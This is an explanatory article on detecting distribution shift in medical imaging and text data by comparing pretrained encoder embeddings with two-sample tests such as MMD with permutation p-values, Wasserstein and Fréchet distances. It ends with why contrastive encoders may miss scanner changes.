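# Detecting distribution shift in images and text with pretrained encoder embeddings

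## Why inputs are monitored and what an embedding is

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to validate a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. It matters because a model's measured accuracy holds only for data that resemble its test data. One way to look for shift is to run old and new inputs through a large neural network pretrained on other data, which turns each image or text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and then test whether the two sets of embeddings differ. Much of the research on this method comes from medical imaging.

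Suppose a hospital uses a classifier that flags chest X-rays with possible lung tumours. The developers tested it on several thousand X-rays with known diagnoses and chose the score above which it flags an image. A year later the hospital replaces its scanners, and the new images are slightly sharper, with a different contrast. The classifier may not work as well on them, but the hospital can't yet check this directly. Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the true diagnoses, and for these patients the diagnoses will come from biopsies and follow-up scans over the next several months.

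Such delays are common. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, note that outcomes can arrive days, weeks or months after the image, that paying experts to label images sooner may cost too much, and that software which extracts labels automatically can itself be affected by the shift. In breast screening the wait is longer. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, used 39 months of follow-up to determine which women had cancer. A hospital could have radiologists re-read a random sample, as *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests for software that reports X-rays without a radiologist. But where disease is rare, samples have to be large. Kelly and colleagues estimate that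 comparing their system with human readers in a single subgroup of women takes roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a post-deployment surveillance plan.

The chest X-ray hospital is invented, but similar problems have occurred in mammography. Kelly and colleagues found that Google's screening system recalled 10.9% of women (called them back for further tests) when the images came from a newer Hologic machine, compared with 6.3% on an older machine from the same maker. The two machines imaged different women, so differences between the patients may explain part of the gap. A software change can also shift the recall rate. In *Impact of Different Mammography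 Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) found that an AI system's recall rate roughly tripled after an upgrade to the mammography equipment. Such upgrades are common. In *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) collected settings from 498 British machines and found seven models, each running between two and seven versions of its workstation software.

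In these cases, the cut-off often fails even though the model can still rank patients by risk. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, tuned a breast cancer classifier's cut-off on one manufacturer's scanner and tested it on images from another's. The classifier still ranked cases well, but its Youden's index (the share of cancers caught plus the share of healthy cases cleared, minus one) was 0.295. Realigning the scores with their old distribution raised it to 0.651. On two other makes of scanner, the uncorrected index was about 0.60 and 0.64, so changing scanners does not always reduce performance this much.

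Even without diagnoses, the hospital can compare the new X-rays with a *reference set*, meaning data on which it knows the classifier's performance. The recent unlabelled inputs being compared are called the *window*. If the window looks like the reference set, there is some reason to think the old accuracy figure still applies. If it does not, the hospital can pay for labels now and re-test the classifier, as Kore and colleagues recommend. The comparison does not yield a new accuracy figure, and a real shift may leave the classifier unharmed.

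### Kinds of shift

The names for distribution shifts overlap because researchers classify shifts in two ways. They use *covariate*, *prevalence* and *concept* shift to specify which part of the statistical relation between input and label has changed, and *acquisition*, *subpopulation* and *semantic* shift to specify the real-world cause of the change.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs while the relation between input and label stays the same. In *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) give the example of a model trained on elderly patients and then used on younger ones, with the same diagnostic logic. In text, a complaints classifier might start to receive long formal letters instead of short messages, while the definition of a complaint stays the same. The model can still become less accurate because it learned only an approximation of the relation,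 which may be poor for inputs that were rare in training.

Acquisition shift is a change in the process that produces the data, such as a different scanner, tissue stain, protocol or file-processing method. In medical images, it can affect resolution, contrast, patient positioning and markings on the image (*RadEdit*, 2023). A text equivalent would be a clinic switching from typed to dictated notes, which introduces new transcription errors.

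Subpopulation shift is a change in the mix of patients or users. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) create it by varying the share of women in a set of chest X-rays in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*. For text, Kore and colleagues cite earlier findings that clinical notes about obese patients contain more negative language, so more such patients would change the notes that a language model receives.

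Semantic shift is a change in the content of images or text. For example, chest X-rays began to show COVID-19 in early 2020. Messages to a company's support inbox shift in the same way when customers start writing about a new product.

In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) separate changes in patients from changes in scanners by treating each image as a product of the patient's true anatomy. A change in the patients alters the anatomy, while a change of scanner alters how anatomy turns into an image. Both can happen at once. In their example, researchers develop a brain tumour model on high-field MRI scans of mostly older patients, and a clinic then uses it with weaker scanners on people of other ages.

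Roschewitz and colleagues (2024) count acquisition and subpopulation shift as forms of covariate shift, and *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) does the same for changes in scanners, protocols and patient populations. Calling these changes covariate shift assumes that the same image still means the same thing. New processing software might break this assumption by giving healthy tissue the grey level that diseased tissue used to have. Dolin and colleagues warn that practitioners usually cannot verify the assumption without further testing. An alarm on the inputs is therefore evidence that the inputs differ, but calling the difference covariate shift is an interpretation.

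Prevalence shift, or label shift, is a change in how common each label is. Guan and colleagues give a disease outbreak as their example; a wave of spam does the same to an email filter. In the usual definition, what each class looks like stays fixed. The meaning of an image then has to move, as some invented numbers show. Say that a certain shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of people with pneumonia and 10% of people without it. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 have pneumonia, 170 show the shadow and 80 of those are ill, or 47%. Let the number with pneumonia rise to 200, and 240 show the shadow, of whom 160 are ill, or 67%. A model that learned the first figure will now underestimate the risk. But the shadow has also gone from 17% of images to 24%, and a test on inputs could pick that up. (Roschewitz and colleagues' 2024 paper defines prevalence shift with the chance of disease given the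 image held fixed. That looks like a slip, since it rules out this standard case.)

Concept shift is a change in the label given to the same input. New clinical guidelines can cause it, and so can replacing senior radiologists with trainees as annotators, which Castro and colleagues call annotation shift. In text, a moderation team might widen its definition of harassment, so a message it allowed last month now breaks the rules.

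A test that uses only inputs cannot detect concept shift when the distribution of inputs stays the same. Such a test computes a statistic from two samples of X-rays. If the X-rays follow the same distribution as before, so does the statistic, and the test raises alarms exactly as often as it would if nothing had changed, even if doctors now diagnose the same X-rays differently. A better encoder or a larger sample cannot help. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) checked this in two domains and found that every label-free indicator moved by exactly zero under pure concept shift, as it had to. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) likewise states that without labels, one can detect only changes that involve the inputs. In practice, a new diagnostic guideline may well arrive together with a new mix of patients. A test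 can then raise an alarm, but the change in patients causes it, not the new guideline.

### The vocabulary of testing

A *two-sample test* is a statistical procedure for judging whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. It starts from the assumption that they do, called the *null hypothesis*. For the hospital, the null hypothesis is that the new scanners made no difference and any gap between the window and the reference set is due to chance. The test measures the gap and works out how large a gap chance alone tends to produce, commonly by pooling the two sets and splitting them at random many times.

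The *p-value* is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. With a p-value of 0.03, an unchanged stream of X-rays would produce such a gap about three times in a hundred. The test does not give the probability that nothing has changed, although people often misread a p-value of 0.03 as a 3% chance of this. With enough images, even a trivial difference produces a small p-value, so a small p-value does not imply a large shift.

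The hospital chooses a cut-off in advance, often 0.05, and treats any p-value below it as an alarm. The cut-off sets the *false alarm rate*, the probability of an alarm when there is no shift. At 0.05, a hospital that tests a new window every week should expect two or three false alarms a year. Lowering the cut-off reduces false alarms but also reduces the test's *power*, the probability that it raises an alarm when a given shift is present.

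Power also depends on the size of the shift and the number of images. Kore and colleagues added men to a set of chest X-rays in growing proportions and ran the same test at several sample sizes. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1. With 4,000, it fell below 0.05 once they increased the share of men by 40%. So if the test raises no alarm on 500 images, that is only weak evidence that the mix of patients hasn't changed. Collecting 4,000 X-rays takes days at a large radiology provider and, as they point out, months at a small one, by which time some of the diagnoses may have arrived.

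### From pixels to embeddings

Raw pixels are a poor basis for the comparison. An X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of about 50,000 numbers, many of which change if the patient stands slightly to the left. Dolin and colleagues note that tests on data with so many dimensions need larger samples and can lose power. Word counts are also a poor basis, because phrases with similar meanings may have no words in common. For example, a doctor would take much the same message from "no sign of infection" and "lungs are clear".

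An *encoder* is a neural network that turns an image or a text into a shorter list of numbers, called an *embedding*. The chest X-ray encoders in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) produce 1,024 numbers per image. A "pretrained" encoder has already been trained on a large collection of data, and a "frozen" one is not trained further, so its embeddings from March and October are comparable. The individual numbers seldom have a readable meaning. A test uses the positions of the embeddings relative to one another, because inputs that are similar, by the standard the network learned in training, get embeddings that lie close together.

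That standard depends on how the encoder was trained. In the traditional method, people label each picture with what it shows, and the network learns to predict the label. The labelled pictures usually come from ImageNet, a large collection of natural photographs. *Self-supervised* encoders need no labels. In contrastive learning, such as the well-known SimCLR method, a program makes two altered copies of each picture, for instance by cropping and recolouring, and the network learns to give the two copies similar embeddings and other pictures different ones. In masked reconstruction, the network learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture. RETFound, an encoder for retinal images, was trained this way. In self-distillation, the network receives one altered copy of a picture and learns to match the output that a slowly updated average of its earlier versions gives for another copy.

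Image-text matching trains an encoder for pictures and an encoder for captions together, so that each picture's embedding lies near that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. The result is a vision-language model. The standard example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Language modelling trains a network to predict hidden or upcoming words, and the numbers in its inner layers can serve as the embedding of a sentence or document.

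*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* describes lower sensitivity to input shifts as an advantage of self-supervised encoders. This is useful for a classifier but could be a defect in a system meant to detect those shifts.

### Which numbers to test

The hospital's tumour classifier is the *monitored model*, the one whose reliability it wants to protect. The simplest numbers to test are this model's own outputs, and a two-sample test on them is an *output test*. Kelly and colleagues used a crude relative of it in their trial at two London screening services. They had set the cut-off on data from about 2016. After roughly two weeks of use in the winter of 2023–24 the system would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, where the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. No cancer outcomes were available yet, so they took the recall rate as a stand-in and moved the cut-off. (The system's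 verdicts had no influence on anyone's care.)

The numbers that the monitored model's last inner layer produces just before the final scores can also serve as an embedding. They require no extra computation, but the model learned them for one task. Roschewitz and colleagues (2024) argue that such features mainly reflect what the task needs and may leave out other properties of the image, including some that a new scanner would change.

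The remaining choice is a separate *monitoring encoder*, a frozen pretrained network that plays no part in the diagnosis and only produces embeddings for the hospital to test for shift. The hospital has to run a second network on every image, but it can pick an encoder with broader training and does not need access to the inside of a classifier that a vendor may keep closed. However, many developers build a classifier by adding a small final layer to a public encoder, in which case a hospital could use that same encoder for both diagnosis and monitoring.

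## From a frozen encoder to an alarm, step by step

After choosing a monitoring encoder, the hospital still has to decide how to get from raw images to an alarm. For example, Roschewitz and colleagues (2024) take the numbers from the encoder's last layer, compress them to 32 per image, compute a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy, and get a p-value from a permutation test. A poor choice at any of these steps can hide a real shift or produce a false one.

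### Preparing the images

Most encoders accept images of one fixed size, often 224 by 224 pixels, while an X-ray can be thousands of pixels wide. Resizing usually averages neighbouring pixels, which can remove the change you want to detect. Suppose the X-rays are 1,792 pixels wide, so that each new pixel is the average of a block of 64 old ones, and the new scanner doubles the random noise in each old pixel from 4 grey levels to 8. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, averaging 64 pixels divides it by 8 (the square root of 64), so the noise in the resized images rises from 0.5 to 1 grey level on a scale of 256. That increase is so small that the embeddings may hardly change, even though a tumour classifier that works at full resolution is exposed to all of the extra noise.

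Other preparation steps have similar effects. Cropping can cut off a label that the new scanner prints in the corner, and stretching every image to the full range of brightness hides an overall change in contrast.

The opposite mistake is to prepare the two sets differently. Two resizing functions can blend pixels slightly differently. If the hospital embedded its reference set last year and has since updated its software, the update alone may trigger an alarm. It is safest to keep the raw reference images and rerun them through the current code.

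### Running the encoder and choosing its output

To produce comparable embeddings, the encoder must have frozen weights and run in evaluation mode rather than training mode. In training mode, some networks rescale each image's values using averages from its batch, so the embedding of one X-ray would depend on which other X-rays the hospital's computer processed with it.

The numbers computed at any layer of a network can serve as the embedding. Early layers tend to respond to edges and texture, and later ones more to whole objects or organs. A test on the last layer may therefore be poor at detecting a change in grain, although this varies by encoder.

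The hospital also has to choose how to *pool* the output, or reduce it to one vector per image. A vision transformer, a common type of encoder, cuts a 224-pixel image into 196 square patches and produces a vector for each. It also produces one for the *class token*, an extra slot that collects information from the whole image. The hospital can use the class token's vector or the average of the patch vectors. The class token's vector summarizes the image in a way that helped in training, so it may leave out whatever the scanner changed. The average dilutes local changes. If a new corner label alters only 2 of the 196 patch vectors, the average moves by about 1% of their average change.

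The same choice arises with text encoders, which produce a vector for each token (a word or part of a word) instead of each patch. Programs often pad short texts with blank tokens to a fixed length. If the average includes the blanks, the embedding partly depends on the text's length, and a run of short messages can look like a change of topic.

### Normalising and compressing

Many pipelines scale each embedding to length one, which keeps only its direction and removes any shift that changes only the lengths. Another option is to standardise each number in the embedding by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. The hospital has to use the same mean and standard deviation for both sets. If it subtracts each set's own mean, both sets end up with a mean of zero and any shift in the mean disappears.

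The next step, compressing the embeddings, is optional. It can help because extra dimensions add noise. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) finds that the test described below loses power as the number of dimensions grows while the size of the shift stays fixed. The usual method is principal component analysis, which keeps only the coordinates along the directions in which the embeddings vary most. This can discard the direction in which a shift lies. For example, differences in patients' build and posture may fill the first 32 directions, while a faint grid pattern from a new detector might move every embedding slightly along the 200th.

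The permutation test below assumes that the two sets were treated the same way before the comparison. The hospital violates this assumption if it computes the directions (or the means for standardising) from the same reference images that it then tests. It can avoid this by computing them from a separate batch of reference images or from both sets pooled.

### The maximum mean discrepancy

The hospital now has two clouds of points and needs one number for the gap between them. The *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, compares the similarity of points within each cloud with the similarity of points across the two. It needs a *kernel*, a function that scores how similar two embeddings are. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel, also called the radial basis function or RBF kernel:

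$$k(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\lVert x-y\rVert$ is the ordinary distance between the embeddings $x$ and $y$. The score is 1 when they coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The *bandwidth* $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls.

Let $x_1,\dots,x_m$ be the reference embeddings and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ those of the window. The standard estimate, from Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, is

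$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2=\bar k_{XX}+\bar k_{YY}-2\,\bar k_{XY}$$

where

$$\bar k_{XX}=\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}k(x_i,x_j),\qquad \bar k_{YY}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}k(y_i,y_j),\qquad \bar k_{XY}=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)$$

Here $\bar k_{XX}$ is the average similarity between two different reference images, and $\bar k_{YY}$ is the same average for the window. The third average, $\bar k_{XY}$, is the similarity between a reference image and a window image. If both sets come from the same distribution, a mixed pair is on average as similar as any other pair, and the three terms cancel apart from random variation. If the window's distribution has shifted, mixed pairs are less similar on average and the total is positive.

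The sums leave out each image's similarity to itself, which is always 1 and would push the first two averages up. This makes the estimate *unbiased*, meaning that it averages out to the true value over many samples. It also lets the estimate fall below zero, even though the squared distance it estimates cannot. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the same formula, so it is still current.

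Gretton and colleagues explain that with a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. A polynomial kernel of degree two, by contrast, cannot separate two distributions that share a mean and a variance but differ in how heavy their tails are. The Gaussian kernel's guarantee applies to the full distributions, not to samples from them.

The usual way to set the bandwidth is to pool the two sets, compute the distance between every pair of embeddings, and let $\sigma$ be the median. Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017), in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*, explain the reason by looking at the extremes. With a tiny bandwidth every image is similar only to itself, and with a huge one all images are equally similar. Both extremes discard everything the data could reveal, so a value in the middle of the distances is a sensible compromise. They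 also note that researchers define the rule in slightly different ways, so two programs that both follow it can give different p-values on the same data. (The formula that Roschewitz and colleagues print divides by twice the median distance where the one above divides by twice its square. Taken literally, it would make the result depend on the units of the embedding. They may have meant the median of the squared distances.)

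In a simulation in *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service*, Yang (2026) applied an approximate form of MMD to artificial embeddings of 768 numbers. With a bandwidth of half the median or more, the test caught every mild and severe shift. At a quarter of the median, it caught 6.5% of the mild shifts and 51.5% of the severe ones. This fits the explanation above, because at that bandwidth two embeddings a median distance apart have a similarity of $e^{-8}$, or about 0.0003. The simulation doesn't show whether the median is the best choice for subtle shifts, because its shifts were large enough to be caught at every other setting.

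There is some reason to doubt that it is. With 2,000 reference images and 500 in the window, 64% of pairs contain two reference images and only 4% contain two window images. The median distance therefore mostly reflects how much ordinary patients differ from one another, which may be far more than a scanner change moves any patient's embedding.

One alternative to MMD is to train a classifier to tell reference images from window images and raise an alarm if it does better than chance. Roschewitz and colleagues decided against this because it requires training a new classifier for every window.

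### Eight embeddings and seventy splits

To interpret an MMD of 0.02, the hospital needs to know what values chance alone produces. It can estimate them by permutation, the random re-splitting of the pooled data described earlier. If nothing has changed, the labels "reference" and "window" are arbitrary, and any other way of assigning them was equally likely. The p-value is the share of splits, including the original, whose MMD is at least as large as that of the original split.

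The whole calculation fits on a page if each embedding is a single number. Let the four reference embeddings be 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the four window embeddings 4, 5, 6 and 7. The 28 pairwise distances have a median of 3, so $\sigma=3$. The average similarity is 0.841 within each set and 0.443 across them, which gives

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2=0.841+0.841-2\times0.443\approx0.795$$

There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight points to call the reference set. An interleaved split, with 0, 2, 4 and 6 on one side, has an MMD estimate of −0.19, which shows that the estimate can be negative. No split exceeds the observed 0.795, but one other split equals it, with 4, 5, 6 and 7 as the reference and 0, 1, 2 and 3 as the window. They are equal because the formula is symmetric when the two sets are the same size. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 0.029.

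No data could have given a lower p-value. A hospital with four images on each side and a cut-off of 0.01 would therefore never get an alarm, however much the window differed from the reference. At a cut-off of 0.05, it gets one only if no split gives a higher estimate than the real one. With a reference of 0, 1, 2 and 4 and a window of 3, 5, 6 and 7, the estimate drops to 0.48, the two perfectly separated splits give higher estimates, and the p-value rises to 4/70, or 0.057.

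With realistic numbers of images, there are far too many splits to try, so programs draw some at random. (This is cheaper than it sounds. The pooled set stays the same, so the program computes the similarities once, about 3.1 million of them for 2,500 images, and only adds them up differently for each split.) If $b$ of $m$ random splits do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

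The added ones count the real split. Many programs leave them out and report $b/m$, which can be exactly zero. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains why this is a problem. A geneticist who tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each will get about 30 p-values of zero even if no gene differs, and a zero passes any cut-off. A company that monitors thousands of data streams would have the same problem. The corrected formula is exact if the random splits all differ from one another and from the real one, as *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves. If splits can repeat, the p-value is slightly too large, which is an error on the safe side.

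The number of permutations affects the false alarm rate less than Yang's results suggest. Yang found a rate of 10% with 50 permutations and 7% with 200, where both should have been 5%, and attributes the excess to the coarseness of p-values from so few permutations. But by Phipson and Smyth's calculation, even the faulty p-value formula $b/m$ would give only 5.9% with 50 permutations, so most of the excess must come from something else, perhaps the limited number of trials.

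Finally, the hospital compares the p-value with the cut-off. It should choose the encoder, layer, pooling and bandwidth before it looks at the window. If it tries five layers and keeps the lowest p-value, a 5% false alarm rate can rise to 23% if the five results are independent. The hospital can also test the finished pipeline on windows drawn from the reference population, where every alarm is false. When Roschewitz and colleagues did this 200 times per setting, the embedding test's false alarm rate stayed close to 5%.

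### Images that belong together

Shuffling the labels is valid only if, when nothing has changed, every shuffled assignment is as likely as the real one. This condition is called *exchangeability*, and it fails when images come in groups. A screening mammogram normally consists of four images, two of each breast, which resemble one another much more than they resemble images of other women. In the real data, all four are in the same set, but shuffling images individually scatters them across both sets and makes the sets more alike. The shuffled gaps are then too small, so an ordinary gap between two groups of women looks extreme.

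The size of the error depends on how alike the grouped images are. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect while optimizing power* (Aarts, Dolan and colleagues, 2015) measures this by the *intracluster correlation*, the variance between groups divided by the total variance. It is 0 if images from one woman are no more alike than images from different women, and 1 if they are identical. Suppose it is 0.8 for one number in the embedding and each woman has four images. The variance of that number's average is then $1+3\times0.8=3.4$ times what it would be for unrelated images, so 1,000 mammograms carry about as much information as 294 independent ones. A test of that average that treats the images as independent, with a cut-off of 0.05, would raise a false alarm about 29% of the time.

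Biologists have measured errors of this size. *Mutational sources of trans-regulatory variation affecting gene expression in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* compares a yeast strain with itself, so p-values below 0.05 should have occurred 5% of the time. An ordinary t-test produced them in 25.3% of cases because yeast grown at the same spot on a plate was more alike than yeast from different spots. *Increasing the reliability of data analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging* simulates permutation tests on series of measurements in which neighbouring time points were moderately correlated. Shuffling single time points gave at least one false positive in 81% of runs, compared with 5.4% for shuffling blocks of 20 points. Each run tested 500 variables at once, so the false positive rate for a single test would be lower than 81%.

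The remedy is to shuffle whole groups. Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015) point out in *Multi-level block permutation* that two groups can be swapped only if they have the same size and internal structure. This is why Roschewitz and colleagues, who permuted mammograms by exam, first kept only exams with exactly four images and only one exam per patient. A simpler option is to average each patient's embeddings into one, though this loses some information.

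Either way, the number of patients limits how low the p-value can go, however many images each patient has. With four patients on each side and fifty X-rays per patient, the minimum is still 2/70. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* describes an extreme case with two rats and ten measurements on each. Treating the twenty measurements as independent gives a p-value of 0.00000027, while the correct analysis gives 0.287.

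### P-values and distances

The p-value depends strongly on the number of images. Suppose the hospital compares averages, and one number in the embedding shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is small. If the observed difference is exactly a tenth, the p-value is 0.48 with 100 images in each set, 0.025 with 1,000, and about 10⁻¹² with 10,000. The shift is the same in all three cases, but the differences that chance can produce shrink as the averages become more precise. The same happens with MMD, whose estimate settles near a fixed positive value while the differences due to chance shrink towards zero. Since no two years of patients are exactly alike, a hospital with enough images will eventually get an alarm from every window.

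In *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024) object to statistical tests for this reason, and their hospital monitoring system, MMC+, reports a distance instead. Even without drift, the raw distance is above zero, because two random samples from the same population are never identical, and it tends to be larger when the samples are small. To correct for this, they draw two random subsets of the reference set, each the size of the window. They measure the distance from one subset to the window and subtract the distance between the two subsets. They repeat this many times and report the average, smallest and largest results. An average near zero means that the window differs from the reference data about as much as two random subsets of the reference data differ from each other.

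The reported range is not a confidence interval. It widens as the number of repetitions grows, and it leaves out the uncertainty from having seen only those patients, because the procedure never resamples the window. A distance also has no natural cut-off, so the hospital still has to choose one. The distance and the p-value are complementary, and a hospital can report both.

For embeddings, Merkow and colleagues use the *Wasserstein distance*, or earth mover's distance. If one set of points is a heap of earth and the other is the shape it should have, the Wasserstein distance is the least work that turns one into the other, where work is the share of earth moved times how far it moves:

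$$W=\min_{\gamma}\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\,\lVert x_i-y_j\rVert$$

Here $\gamma_{ij}$ is the share moved from $x_i$ to $y_j$. Each reference point sends out $1/m$ of the total and each window point receives $1/n$. In the example with eight points, every reference point moves 4 units, so $W=4$. If the window were at 400, 401, 402 and 403, the distance would be 400. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, a common alternative for single numbers, is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. It would be 1 in both cases because the reference and window points do not overlap.

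The *Fréchet distance* is a shortcut. It summarises each set by its mean $\mu$ and its covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each number in the embedding varies and how the numbers vary together:

$$d^2=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

The trace, $\mathrm{Tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For two bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, the result is the version of the Wasserstein distance that uses squared distances. In the example, the means are 1.5 and 5.5 and the variances are equal, so $d$ is again 4. Researchers who build image generators call this measure the Fréchet Inception Distance and use it to compare generated pictures with real ones. It does not detect differences that leave the mean and covariance unchanged. It also needs a lot of data, because an embedding of 1,024 numbers has a covariance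 matrix with 524,800 distinct entries, too many to estimate accurately from a window of 500 images.

### What an alarm implies about the images

If the test is right that the two sets of embeddings come from different distributions, then the images do too. To prove this, let $f$ be the full map from raw image to embedding, including the resizing. Let $X$ be a random reference image, $Y$ a random window image, $A$ any set of embeddings, and $f^{-1}(A)$ the set of images whose embeddings lie in $A$.

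1. If $X$ and $Y$ have the same distribution, then $P(f(X)\in A)=P(X\in f^{-1}(A))=P(Y\in f^{-1}(A))=P(f(Y)\in A)$.
2. So identically distributed images always give identically distributed embeddings, and if the embeddings differ in distribution, the images must as well.

The proof requires $f$ to be the same for both sets, so a software update between last year's embeddings and this year's can invalidate the conclusion. The proof has no other requirements for the encoder. Even a network with random weights would satisfy it, although the test might have little power.

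However, the distribution of images can change while the distribution of embeddings stays the same. An extreme example is an encoder that gives every image the embedding 0. A less extreme example is an encoder that gives an X-ray and its mirror image the same embedding. If a new scanner's software flips every image left to right, nearly all the hearts appear on the wrong side, but the embeddings do not change, and a larger window would not help detect the shift.

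## Changes an encoder was trained to ignore

Developers train many encoders to give a picture and its mirror image similar embeddings. The same training makes them less sensitive to crops, colour changes and blur. A new scanner could alter X-rays in ways that resemble several of these changes, so a hospital that monitors its X-rays with such an encoder might miss the effects of the new scanner.

### How contrastive training works

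The standard example of contrastive learning is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. One training step works as follows:

1. The program draws a batch of $N$ pictures, by default 4,096.
2. It makes two altered copies of each picture. It cuts out a random part and enlarges or shrinks it to a fixed size, sometimes flips it left to right, distorts the colours, and blurs it.
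3. The encoder turns each copy into an embedding $h$ of 2,048 numbers. A small extra network, the *projection head*, turns $h$ into a vector $z$ of 128 numbers.
4. The program computes a loss from the vectors $z$ and adjusts both networks to reduce it.

If $i$ and $j$ are the two copies of one picture, their loss is

$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp(s_{i,j}/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(s_{i,k}/\tau)}$$

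Here $s_{i,k}$ is the cosine similarity of $z_i$ and $z_k$, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The sum runs over every copy in the batch except $i$, including $j$. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss is small when copy $i$ is much more similar to $j$ than to the copies of other pictures. After training, developers discard the projection head and use $h$ as the embedding.

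If the vectors record a picture's overall colour, the two copies become less similar, because the program has recoloured them at random. For example, if their similarity drops from 0.8 to 0.5, while 100 copies of other pictures all have a similarity of 0 to the first copy, the loss at a temperature of 0.1 rises from 0.03 to 0.52. Training can lower the loss again by removing colour, or anything else that the alterations change, from the vectors. It cannot remove everything, because if all copies had the same vector, the loss would be $\log(2N-1)$, or about 9 for a batch of 4,096 pictures.

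Contrastive training recolours the crops because two crops of one picture usually have similar colours, and a network could otherwise match them by colour alone and learn little about what they show. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, making the colour distortion eight times stronger raised the accuracy of a classifier built on the embeddings from 59.6% to 63.2%. The same change lowered the accuracy of networks trained on labels from 77.0% to 75.7%. Developers who want a good classifier therefore have a reason to use strong alterations in contrastive training, even though these may make the encoder worse for monitoring.

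Masked reconstruction isn't designed to make an encoder ignore changes in how an image was acquired. Recording brightness helps the network, because it can use the brightness of the visible part of a picture to predict the hidden part. But the network may still miss some acquisition changes. It gains little by recording fine grain, because it can't predict the exact random noise in the hidden part from the visible part. Some versions also rescale each hidden patch to a standard brightness and contrast before measuring the error, which makes brightness less useful.

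Self-distillation is closer to contrastive learning, because the network has to match its output for one altered copy of a picture to the output for another. The colours of each copy are changed at random, so the colours of the first don't help the network match the second. Meta trained DINOv2, a widely used self-distillation encoder, on pictures with random colour changes, greyscale conversion and blur.

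### Content and style

*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proves that under certain conditions such training removes the altered properties completely. The paper describes each picture by two kinds of hidden variables: *content*, $c$, which the alterations never change, and *style*, $s$, which they may change. A picture is $x=f(c,s)$ and its altered copy is $\tilde x=f(c,\tilde s)$. The split depends only on the alterations, so if the program changes colours, colour counts as style, even if a pathologist needs it for the diagnosis.

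The theorem is about an encoder $g$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x)-g(\tilde x)\rVert^2-H(g(x))$$

The first term is the average squared distance between the embeddings of a picture and its altered copy. The second, $H$, is the entropy of the embeddings, which is larger when they are more spread out. SimCLR's loss approaches a combination of this kind as the number of other pictures in the batch grows. The theorem concludes that $g(x)=h(c)$ for some invertible function $h$ (a function here, not SimCLR's embedding), so the embedding contains all of the content and none of the style. In outline, the proof goes:

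1. Some encoder gives both copies the same embedding and also spreads the embeddings as widely as possible. Any encoder that minimises the sum must therefore do both.
2. If $g$ depended on style, some alterations would move the embedding and the first term would be above zero. So $g$ depends on content alone.
3. An encoder that merged different contents could not spread its embeddings as widely, so $g$ keeps all of the content.

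If a new scanner changes only style, the distribution of $c$ stays the same, and therefore so does that of $h(c)$, so no two-sample test on these embeddings can detect the change.

The theorem's assumptions are strong. Each picture has to correspond to exactly one combination of content and style, and the hidden variables have to be continuous, with practically every combination of values possible. The alterations must have some chance of changing each style variable and must never change content, but a random crop of an X-ray can break this rule by cutting out the tumour. The embedding needs exactly as many numbers as there are content variables, and training has to reach the true minimum of the loss. SimCLR also applies its loss to $z$, so the theorem does not directly cover $h$, the embedding that people use.

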